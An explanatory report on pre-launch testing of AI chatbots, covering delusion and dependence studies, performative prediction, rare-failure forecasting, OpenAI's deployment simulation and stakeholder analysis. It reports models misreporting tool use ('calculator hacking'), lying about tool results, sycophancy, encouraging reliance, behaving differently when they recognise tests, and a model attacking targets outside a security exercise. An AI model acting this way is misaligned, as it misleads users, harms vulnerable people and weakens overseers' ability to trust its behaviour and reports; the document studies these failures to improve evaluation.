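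In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how earlier messages affect a model's replies. They collected conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, from 18 people who said chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and had newer models answer the same messages. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with up to 20 messages of context, and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

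All the models showed some of the behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing a delusion. In the messages tested, GPT-4o showed such behaviours 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently better. The percentages are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose harmful conversations. The model that graded the replies also agreed only moderately well with human annotators.

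This method also can't show how a model's replies would affect the user over the course of a conversation, which matters for gradual harm. After each reply, the test returns to the original transcript, so the user's next message is the one he sent to the old chatbot. A better reply might have calmed him, or he might have rejected it and gone elsewhere. *AI Psychosis* (2026) instead uses simulated users, who can react to what the model says, but nobody knows how closely they resemble people who are ill.

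Dependence is even harder to test for, because it is a change in the user. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, measured it directly. By the end, participants were somewhat more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialised slightly less with other people, though they were also slightly less lonely. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the changes in loneliness and socialising could be due to something else, such as the holidays. Participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes, but the study didn't assign people to heavy use, so those who were already struggling may have turned to it more.

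Serious cases involve a small share of users but a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates don't measure how many people became ill or attached because of ChatGPT, since some would have had psychosis or mania anyway.

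Some warning signs are also spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one chat to the next for a limited time. OpenAI says its latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in tests of long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It does not give the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the model still fails.

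Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued through 2026. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes one alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later killed herself. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists their claims, which include product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deliberate encouragement of suicide. These are all allegations, and although transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, the plaintiffs must also persuade a court that the harm would not have happened without it.

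### When predictions change what they predict

Training on users' clicks is one example of a wider problem, in which a released system affects the data its maker later uses to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem mathematically and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank may charge an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts that they are likely to default on a loan, and the high rate makes default more likely.

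Write θ for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the maker releases. Here each model produces its own data, and retraining means choosing the settings that best fit the data produced by the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(θₜ)

Retraining settles when it reaches a model that already fits its own data best. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers:

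- ε measures how strongly the data react. If the settings move by one unit, the data move by at most ε.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best fit.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below one, so retraining settles at the same stable point wherever it starts. For a model that predicts one number and minimises squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1.

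If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an example from the paper, an event happens when the prediction is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. A model that predicts 1 is wrong, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. That is also wrong, so the predictions alternate forever.

For a case that does settle, suppose a lender's customers default at a rate of 0.2 plus half of the last prediction the lender published. Before launch the lender has published nothing, so testers measure a rate of 0.2, and a model that predicts 0.2 looks perfect. Once the lender publishes that prediction, the rate rises to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The lender retrains the model to predict 0.3, and the rate rises to 0.35. After the next retraining it rises to 0.375. It eventually settles at 0.4, twice the rate measured before launch, because 0.2 plus half of 0.4 is 0.4.

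In general, a starting rate *a* settles at *a*/(1 − ε). Here ε is 0.5, so the rate doubles. If ε were 0.9, the theorem would still apply and retraining would still settle, but a starting rate of 0.02 would rise tenfold to 0.2.

At the stable point, the lender predicts that 40% of customers will default, and 40% do. A stable model "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to", as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) puts it, but another model may do better. If the lender deliberately made a wrong prediction, a default risk of zero for everyone, only 20% would default, half as many as before. The average squared error would also fall, from 0.24 to 0.20.

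Something similar could happen with a chatbot. A flattering model might keep users who like flattery and lose the rest, and training on the remaining users' clicks would then reward more flattery. But the theorem doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for six months may rate a reply quite differently from a newcomer. The April 2025 update is also weak evidence of a continuing loop, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. It suggests that training on clicks can reward flattery, but doesn't show what many rounds of that training would do.

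### What a longer or differently scored test would have shown

For the April update, OpenAI needed to score replies for sycophancy more than it needed a longer test. The reply about the cereal café was already flattering on the first message, so a few hundred similar questions would probably have exposed the problem in HH. Comparing HH only with GG, the version before it, would have been risky because GG was also too flattering, and a slightly worse candidate might have passed. Comparing the model's answers with people's answers to the same questions would avoid this.

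A longer A/B test scored in the same way might have made HH look even better. OpenAI counted daily return in a model's favour, but people return every day to tools they have become dependent on as well as to tools they find useful. To tell these apart, the company would have had to ask users how they were sleeping, or whether they were still seeing their friends.

Tests with longer conversations expose failing safeguards and false agreement, and they are fairly cheap because a program can play the user. Testing for dependence requires real people, several weeks and a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot. Even then, severe harm may be too rare to appear. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a study of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one such person that week. Researchers would need about 14,000 participants to expect ten, and far more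 to tell whether the chatbot had made any difference.

The lender could have found its feedback effect before the full launch by showing a few customers their predictions, but not with any test that kept the predictions private. Those customers would have defaulted at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the lender could then have calculated the final rate of 0.4, assuming the effect grows linearly. This works if each customer reacts to their own prediction. A traffic forecast affects drivers partly through what all the other drivers do, so showing it to a few drivers would barely change traffic and would not reveal the problem.

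## How much tests on a sample can reveal before launch

Testers see only a sample of what a system will do, and a clean result can mislead them for four reasons. They may have run too few trials to see a rare failure. Their trials may not resemble real use. The model may behave differently when it detects a test. Or the system may fail in a way that nobody thought to measure, as when OpenAI reviewed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy. Running more trials makes rare failures easier to catch, but it helps little if the trials use questions that nobody would really ask.

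### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and each trial is an independent random draw from those uses. A single trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failure want to know how large *p* could be before that clean record becomes implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the largest plausible *p* solves

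(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The table applies the rule to a system that people use 10 million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that remain possible |
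|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, so a system that passes 3,000 trials may never fail, but the trials alone can't rule out 10,000 failures a day. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in reverse to show that testers with 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%.

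Real tests also reveal less than the rule implies. If a grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If testers produce 3,000 trials by rewording 30 questions a hundred times each, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A pass-or-fail test loses information because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely words, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

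An automated grader decided which replies were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many replies. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag about 63% of the requests even if no reply was harmful. But it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that testing hasn't yet produced. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt with a *p* of 1% and a prompt with a *p* of one in a billion will both usually pass a single trial, but the 1% prompt is far more worrying. The developer wants to know the highest *p* among the many more prompts that will arrive after launch.

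To find out, Jones and colleagues convert each *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The logarithms are natural, and a higher *p* gives a higher ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that on this scale the rarest scores often follow a straight line. If one prompt in *n* scores at least ψ, then

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest scores in the test. Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, the score to expect from the top prompt among *n* is

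ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper has a mistaken minus sign before *b* in this last step. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form.

Suppose the top prompt has a *p* of 0.06% among 100 prompts and 1.1% among 1,000. Their scores are about −2.00 and −1.51, and the line through them has *a* ≈ −4.63 and *b* ≈ −13.9. For 100,000 prompts, log *n* is about 11.5, so ψ is about −0.51 and *p* is about 19%. (The misprinted version would give over 99%. It would also give 98% for the original 100 prompts, where the answer should be 0.06%.)

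The pattern is quicker to see in −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a prompt causes a failure. This value is 7.4 for the top prompt among 100 and 4.5 for the top among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by about 0.61, so it falls to 2.7 at 10,000 prompts (*p* = 6%) and 1.7 at 100,000 (*p* = 19%). A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 prompts once might well have seen no failure, yet would have reason to expect that somebody will eventually send a prompt that causes one in about a fifth of attempts.

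Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 19% would fall within it if the true value were 2%. Some errors were much larger, and the average error across settings was about a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is better than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

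In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated without generating any replies. But harmful answers can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies and counted any that contained a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

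Danger can also come from many slightly risky prompts. If people send 10,000 prompts that each have a 0.03% chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 95%. Jones and colleagues also found a high total risk in their data even where no individual prompt was likely to produce a harmful reply.

### Better estimates, and a way for the forecast to fail

Measuring small probabilities with this method takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce it by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies readily. They then weight each harmful reply according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model gives harmful replies half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original gives a harmful reply about once in 10,000 replies.

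The researchers could estimate failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would contain no failure about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues also asked another model to reword each request in ways that weren't meant to trick anyone. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, a model they tested, rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings. So a developer who precisely measures the risk for one wording may still know little about how the model handles the same question worded differently.

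Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, propose a method that needs only the model's replies. They point out that automated red teaming finds failures without showing how likely they are, because it moves away from ordinary prompts. Their method approaches rare behaviour in stages. For example, a tester might keep the worst tenth of the replies, try variations on the prompts that caused them, and keep the worst tenth again. After four rounds, the remaining replies are as bad as the worst one in 10,000 of the original set, and the tester still knows how rare they are.

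Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. But a computer assembled the prompts from random numbers, and the researchers say the probabilities shouldn't be read as rates in real use.

Even with precise measurements, the forecast can be wrong if the pattern in the sample doesn't continue beyond it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings at a few shallow depths. The prediction works if the temperature keeps changing in the same way, but shallow readings wouldn't reveal a cold spring at the bottom.

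Schwarzer and Niekum show that the same thing can happen with prompts. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks meant to make a model reveal a password. A test of 44 prompts usually included no such attack, while a simulated launch with 891 prompts usually included at least one. The line fitted to the test results therefore reflected only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast was too low. They calculate that the method otherwise tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error.

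The forecast also failed on messages that real people had written. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, in one case by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its rare failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and made the worst failures less likely. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in a reply, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

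### Replaying real conversations

One way to make trials more representative is to take them from real use. OpenAI published its method for doing this, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of messages that people sent to an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
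2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list.
4. The researchers fix the list and the instructions for a grading model, which labels every reply. The share of replies in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

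The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. The sample came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached.

The company's existing method was to test models on difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Across three launches, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for testing on difficult prompts. Three of the six cases that the older method got wrong concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores couldn't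 show a change. The comparison is encouraging, but nine of the 13 predictions were retrospective.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at those categories favors the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong where a rate changed a lot, and nobody knows before launch which rates will do so.

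The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

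The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful in deciding whether to launch, since the rate did triple. But a reviewer who trusted the forecasts would also have expected emotional reliance to become slightly less common, and it more than doubled.

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that neither the model nor the users' messages differed from real use. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggests that they came from differences between the replay software and the live product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

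Publishing forecasts that others can check is an advance, although not all of these were made before launch. The team registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the software and registered a new set after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

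The forecasts and the "real" rates come from the same grader. If it consistently misses some kind of bad reply, the two will match, but both will be too low.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. It worked surprisingly well for ordinary chat, with predictions usually within about a factor of three of the real rates. But for six categories, mostly involving tool use or longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Most of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Adding more conversations like these wouldn't have helped them much in predicting how a model behaves when it spends an hour editing files.

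### Models that recognise a test

Even a large set of well-chosen questions can mislead if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

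A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, the model identified every record as a test when asked, but never mentioned in its written reasoning that somebody might be testing its alignment. In tests designed to tempt it into scheming, it mentioned this possibility in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to be a bigger problem for tests of whether a model can be trusted than for tests of whether it can write code.

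Replayed conversations may become less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks that the company's staff had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Coding tasks are harder to replay than chats because another model has to invent the responses of websites and other tools. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

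Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in this simulation, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. The researchers then excluded every task in which either model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. If Astra had behaved well only because it suspected a test, the difference should have shrunk, but it grew slightly, to 57% fewer flags. This is decent evidence that Astra did behave better. However, the check works only for suspicions that a model writes down, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

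Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader plan against the wishes of the people in charge. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000 tasks. This bound holds only if the tasks are representative and the grader would have detected them.

Apollo Research, an AI safety lab that also tested Astra, found that the model's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

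A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, and it often considered in its reasoning that the situation might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that nobody could get hurt, the exercises exaggerate the danger. But a model that can recognise a simulation may also sometimes mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

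### Failures nobody thought to score

A replay can produce a new kind of failure that nobody predicted, but someone or something still has to notice it. The audit in OpenAI's third step is meant to do this. Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, and found that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before release. Nobody had written a test for a model that presents its sums as web searches, so this is a good example of what replaying can add. However, it is the only example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

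An audit for new kinds of misbehaviour needs more evidence than a test for a known failure, partly because a single odd reply is easy to dismiss. If a particular behaviour never appears in 700,000 conversations, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in 230,000. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that they would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds, any of which they might miss. These two assumptions raised the rate they could hope to rule out to about one in 35,000.

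Instead of working from a list of failures, Sheahan and Carroll asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply from 15 models contained anything it considered misaligned. This avoids having to name every failure in advance, but the results depend on what the judging model counts as misaligned. A judge that favours warm, agreeable replies might not flag a flattering one. The researchers also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may be lenient towards other OpenAI models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, ranked the 15 in nearly the same order.

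### What a replay leaves out

Old conversations can't contain tricks that no user had tried or requests for features that didn't exist yet. When Meta let people put strangers from Instagram into generated pictures, earlier chats couldn't have shown whom they would choose or how those strangers would react. Williams and colleagues caution against taking their good results within one series of models as evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do.

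A replay also stops after one reply. It may start in the middle of a long conversation, so it can reveal a safeguard that fails after 200 messages. But as in Moore and colleagues' replays of delusional conversations, it doesn't show how the person would have answered the new model, or whether they would have come back the next evening. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates. That suggests one reply is often enough to estimate how often a model gives a certain type of bad reply, but one reply reveals little about whether someone will become dependent on the model over several months. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance separately, with simulated users who react to what the model says. Those conversations are deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often such problems occur in real use.

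Tests on a sample can easily miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including one, and a company would need 30 million for a 95% chance. A service with ten million conversations a day would have one such failure a day on average. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their altered model. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with those that only a new feature makes possible.

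Finally, the grader sees only the transcript. OpenAI's category for fabricated facts covers statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they aren't. If a chatbot invents a tenant's unpaid rent without any sign of doubt, that category doesn't apply, and the grader can't look up the tenant's payments. The grader also can't see how the letter affects the next landlord's decision, because the transcript ends before the landlord reads it.

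## What stakeholder analysis can anticipate

Before launch, a team doing stakeholder analysis lists everyone the system may affect, including people who will never use it, and how it could harm each of them. For example, the team can work out without reading transcripts that a landlord may act on a chatbot's false letter about a tenant. The team can start before it has a working model, and it can consider features that don't appear in any past conversation.

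### The procedure

Published versions differ, but a usable one has five steps:

1. List the uses. The team writes down what it expects people to do with the system, and then what else they might do with it, including misuse.
2. List the people. For each use, the team names who operates the system, who appears in its input or output, who acts on the output and who has to live with the result.
3. Imagine a careless user, a hostile user and a vulnerable user, such as a child or someone in a mental health crisis, and write down what each would bring about.
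4. Rate the likelihood and severity of each harm.
5. For each of the worst harms, name a change to the product or a stop condition, which is a test result, fixed in advance, that would prevent the launch.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) covers most of these steps. A team describes its system and where people will use it, then answers questions about each intended use. The central item is a table of stakeholders, with columns for benefits and harms. The team then describes predictable failures and misuse, and considers whether misuse would affect marginalised groups differently.

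Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) accompanies the form with prompts on ten kinds of stakeholder, from end users to malicious actors and passers-by. It also advises teams to think like a hacker, consider what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagine a very negative news story about it.

The guide's worked example is a system that predicts how long surgical patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The imaginary team realises that insurers could use the predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays. It also realises that patients on low incomes may have gone home early in the past because of money, so the system may predict short stays for them even when they are very ill. An accuracy test on the hospital's records could easily miss this, because the predictions would match the records of those early departures.

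Microsoft's version is weaker on the last two steps. The template has no column for likelihood or severity, so it lists a nuisance the same way as a fatal error. A separate rule partly makes up for this: teams must report a system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could seriously injure someone, threaten human rights, or affect someone's legal position or access to things like housing and credit. The template also has no place for a stop condition. In the hospital example, the team promises to "reassess the system design" if it finds disparities between groups of patients, but it doesn't specify how large a disparity would count, so it could keep that promise and still launch.

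### A photo editor for strangers' pictures

Suppose it is late 2025, and a social network plans an assistant that will edit any photo on the site when any user asks, and post the result as a public reply. Nobody outside the company has tried it. The team knows that students in Almendralejo used a nudification app on their classmates, and that people on social networks copy each other's tricks.

The intended uses include restoring old photos, removing a stranger from a holiday picture and making jokes. The people affected include whoever asks for the edit, whoever posted the photo, anyone who mistakes the result for a real picture, and everyone in the photo, some of whom may not have an account.

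Microsoft's prompts don't quite fit a woman who appears in a photo. The guide describes bystanders as people in the vicinity of the system, and decision subjects as people the system evaluates, monitors or makes predictions about, and she is neither. The guide does mention "data subjects" in passing, and the team might also think of her when it considers misuse, but the team would identify her immediately if it asked who is in the picture.

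The table shows part of what the team might write.

| User | Request | Person harmed | Likelihood | Severity | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | A joke about a stranger's appearance | The stranger | High | Moderate | Let people block edits of their photos |
| Careless | Flames added to a photo of a protest | The protesters, and people who believe it | Moderate | Moderate | Put a visible label on every edit |
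| Hostile | A former partner in transparent clothes | The former partner | High | High | Refuse sexualised edits of real people |
| Hostile | A neighbour added to a crime scene | The neighbour | Moderate | High | Refuse to add real people to such scenes |
| Vulnerable | A thinner version of the user, every day | The user | Moderate | High for a few | Limit repeated edits of the user's own body |

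These ratings are guesses, but the team doesn't need precise numbers to see which row matters most. If people make a million requests a day and only one in 10,000 is for a sexualised picture of a real person, that is 100 a day. Each picture would appear under the victim's post, where friends and colleagues could see it, and deleting it wouldn't remove the copies.

The team could allow edits only by the account that posted the photo. This would stop most harassment in replies, but a harasser could still upload a copy of the photo himself, so the assistant must also refuse sexualised edits. To test this, staff volunteers could make 300 differently worded requests for such edits of their own photos, and the team would postpone the launch if even one succeeded. Passing this test would be only a minimum standard because, by the rule of three, 300 refusals in a row are still compatible with a failure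 rate of up to 1%. At 100 such requests a day, that rate would mean one sexualised picture a day.

X users began making this kind of request to Grok in late December 2025. Anyone who works through the example now knows that, so it deserves the same suspicion as other judgments made in hindsight. But it passes the fair test applied earlier to Tay, because the evidence was already public, the questions are general, and the maker could have acted on the answers. The procedure also raises worries that may come to little, such as the flames at the protest. A list of worries is much more useful if it ranks the real harm first than if it merely includes it. This list would rank it first because the motive is common, the request takes one sentence, and people already pay for apps that do the same thing.

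### Harm that begins in training

Stakeholder analysis examines what people want and what they will do to get it, so it is less useful for anticipating harms that begin in a model's training.

Suppose a company plans to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards that train its chatbot, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update. The change adds no new feature or kind of user, so a team that fills in an assessment form one use at a time might see nothing to analyse. Microsoft wants teams to update an assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage, but a change in rewards may not coincide with any of these.

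If the team does carry out the analysis, it can imagine the three users. A careless user clicks thumbs-up when the chatbot praises a bad business plan. A hostile group votes in bulk for replies that suit it. A man who believes he has discovered a cosmic secret rewards the reply that agrees with him. The team can predict from these cases that the clicks will push the chatbot towards agreement and praise, and that this may harm the man's family as well as the man.

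The team can't work out how large the effect will be, because that depends on how the clicks interact with everything else in training, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The team also doesn't know how many users resemble the man with the secret. So it can anticipate the harm only in part, but the analysis does give it a reason to run the sycophancy test that OpenAI's review lacked.

The procedure does little to predict that a model will misreport its use of tools, as GPT-5.1 did when it presented its calculations as web searches. Careless, hostile or vulnerable users don't cause this behaviour, and nobody has a motive for it. Listing the stakeholders doesn't help either, because the behaviour could affect anyone who relies on the model's account of its work.

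A team could still write "the model may misreport what it did", and someone who knew that earlier models had lied about tools probably would. But that entry covers too many behaviours to suggest a particular test. Replaying real conversations and auditing the replies is a better way to find a specific quirk. Once the quirk is found, stakeholder analysis can help the team identify who might be misled, such as an accountant who thinks a figure came from a published source.

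### Failures of imagination

In 2020, the AI research conference NeurIPS began asking researchers to describe the possible harmful effects of the work they submitted. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined these descriptions in 35 accepted papers in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. They take the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and use it for visions of the future that are too limited to capture how complicated reality will be.

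Some of the researchers wrote as if harm happens only in war or mass disasters. Others blamed future engineers or malicious users for anything that might go wrong, or suggested that theoretical work was exempt. According to one paper, a failure of its method might confuse engineers but would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Better statements considered several groups of people, admitted uncertainty and gave concrete examples of failure. The survey by Boyarskaya and colleagues is evidence that these faults exist, but they don't report how common each one was.

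Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that researchers and practitioners often fail to anticipate harm because of failures of imagination. They think long checklists don't fully solve the problem, because checklists tend to be too general for the particular system and may even limit which harms people think of. They want teams to think about each system in its setting, asking who is vulnerable, how much control those people have over what the system does, and whether the harm would come at once or build up.

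Some people haven't tried to imagine any harm. For *Farsight* (2024), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI (RAI) said they usually thought about harm while writing prompts, but none of the six without it said so. Employees like these already have plenty of templates and frameworks available, according to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), which is about getting reluctant practitioners to do RAI work.

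"Failure of imagination" is too generous a description of some launches, because the team thought of the woman in the photo and launched anyway. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a team overlooked her or went ahead regardless, because companies rarely publish their stakeholder lists. Better prompts would help a team that overlooked her, but a team that went ahead regardless needs somebody with the power to stop the launch. At OpenAI, Gretchen Krueger had seen disturbing answers years before the deaths that led to lawsuits, so the problem there was not only a lack of imagination.

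### Tools that suggest harms

Researchers have built several tools to help people think of harms. One of them, *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), starts from a description of how someone plans to use an AI system. It combines common kinds of bad AI behaviour with different stakeholders and generates examples of what could happen to each. The evaluation included interviews with responsible-AI researchers, who can judge whether an example is sensible but not whether it will come true.

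*BLIP* (2024) collects online articles about undesirable consequences that digital technology has already had, then summarises and sorts them. Computer science researchers who used it considered more consequences, and more varied ones, than when they relied on their own knowledge or an ordinary web search. In a follow-up, six researchers each found several consequences relevant to their own projects in less than 15 minutes on average.

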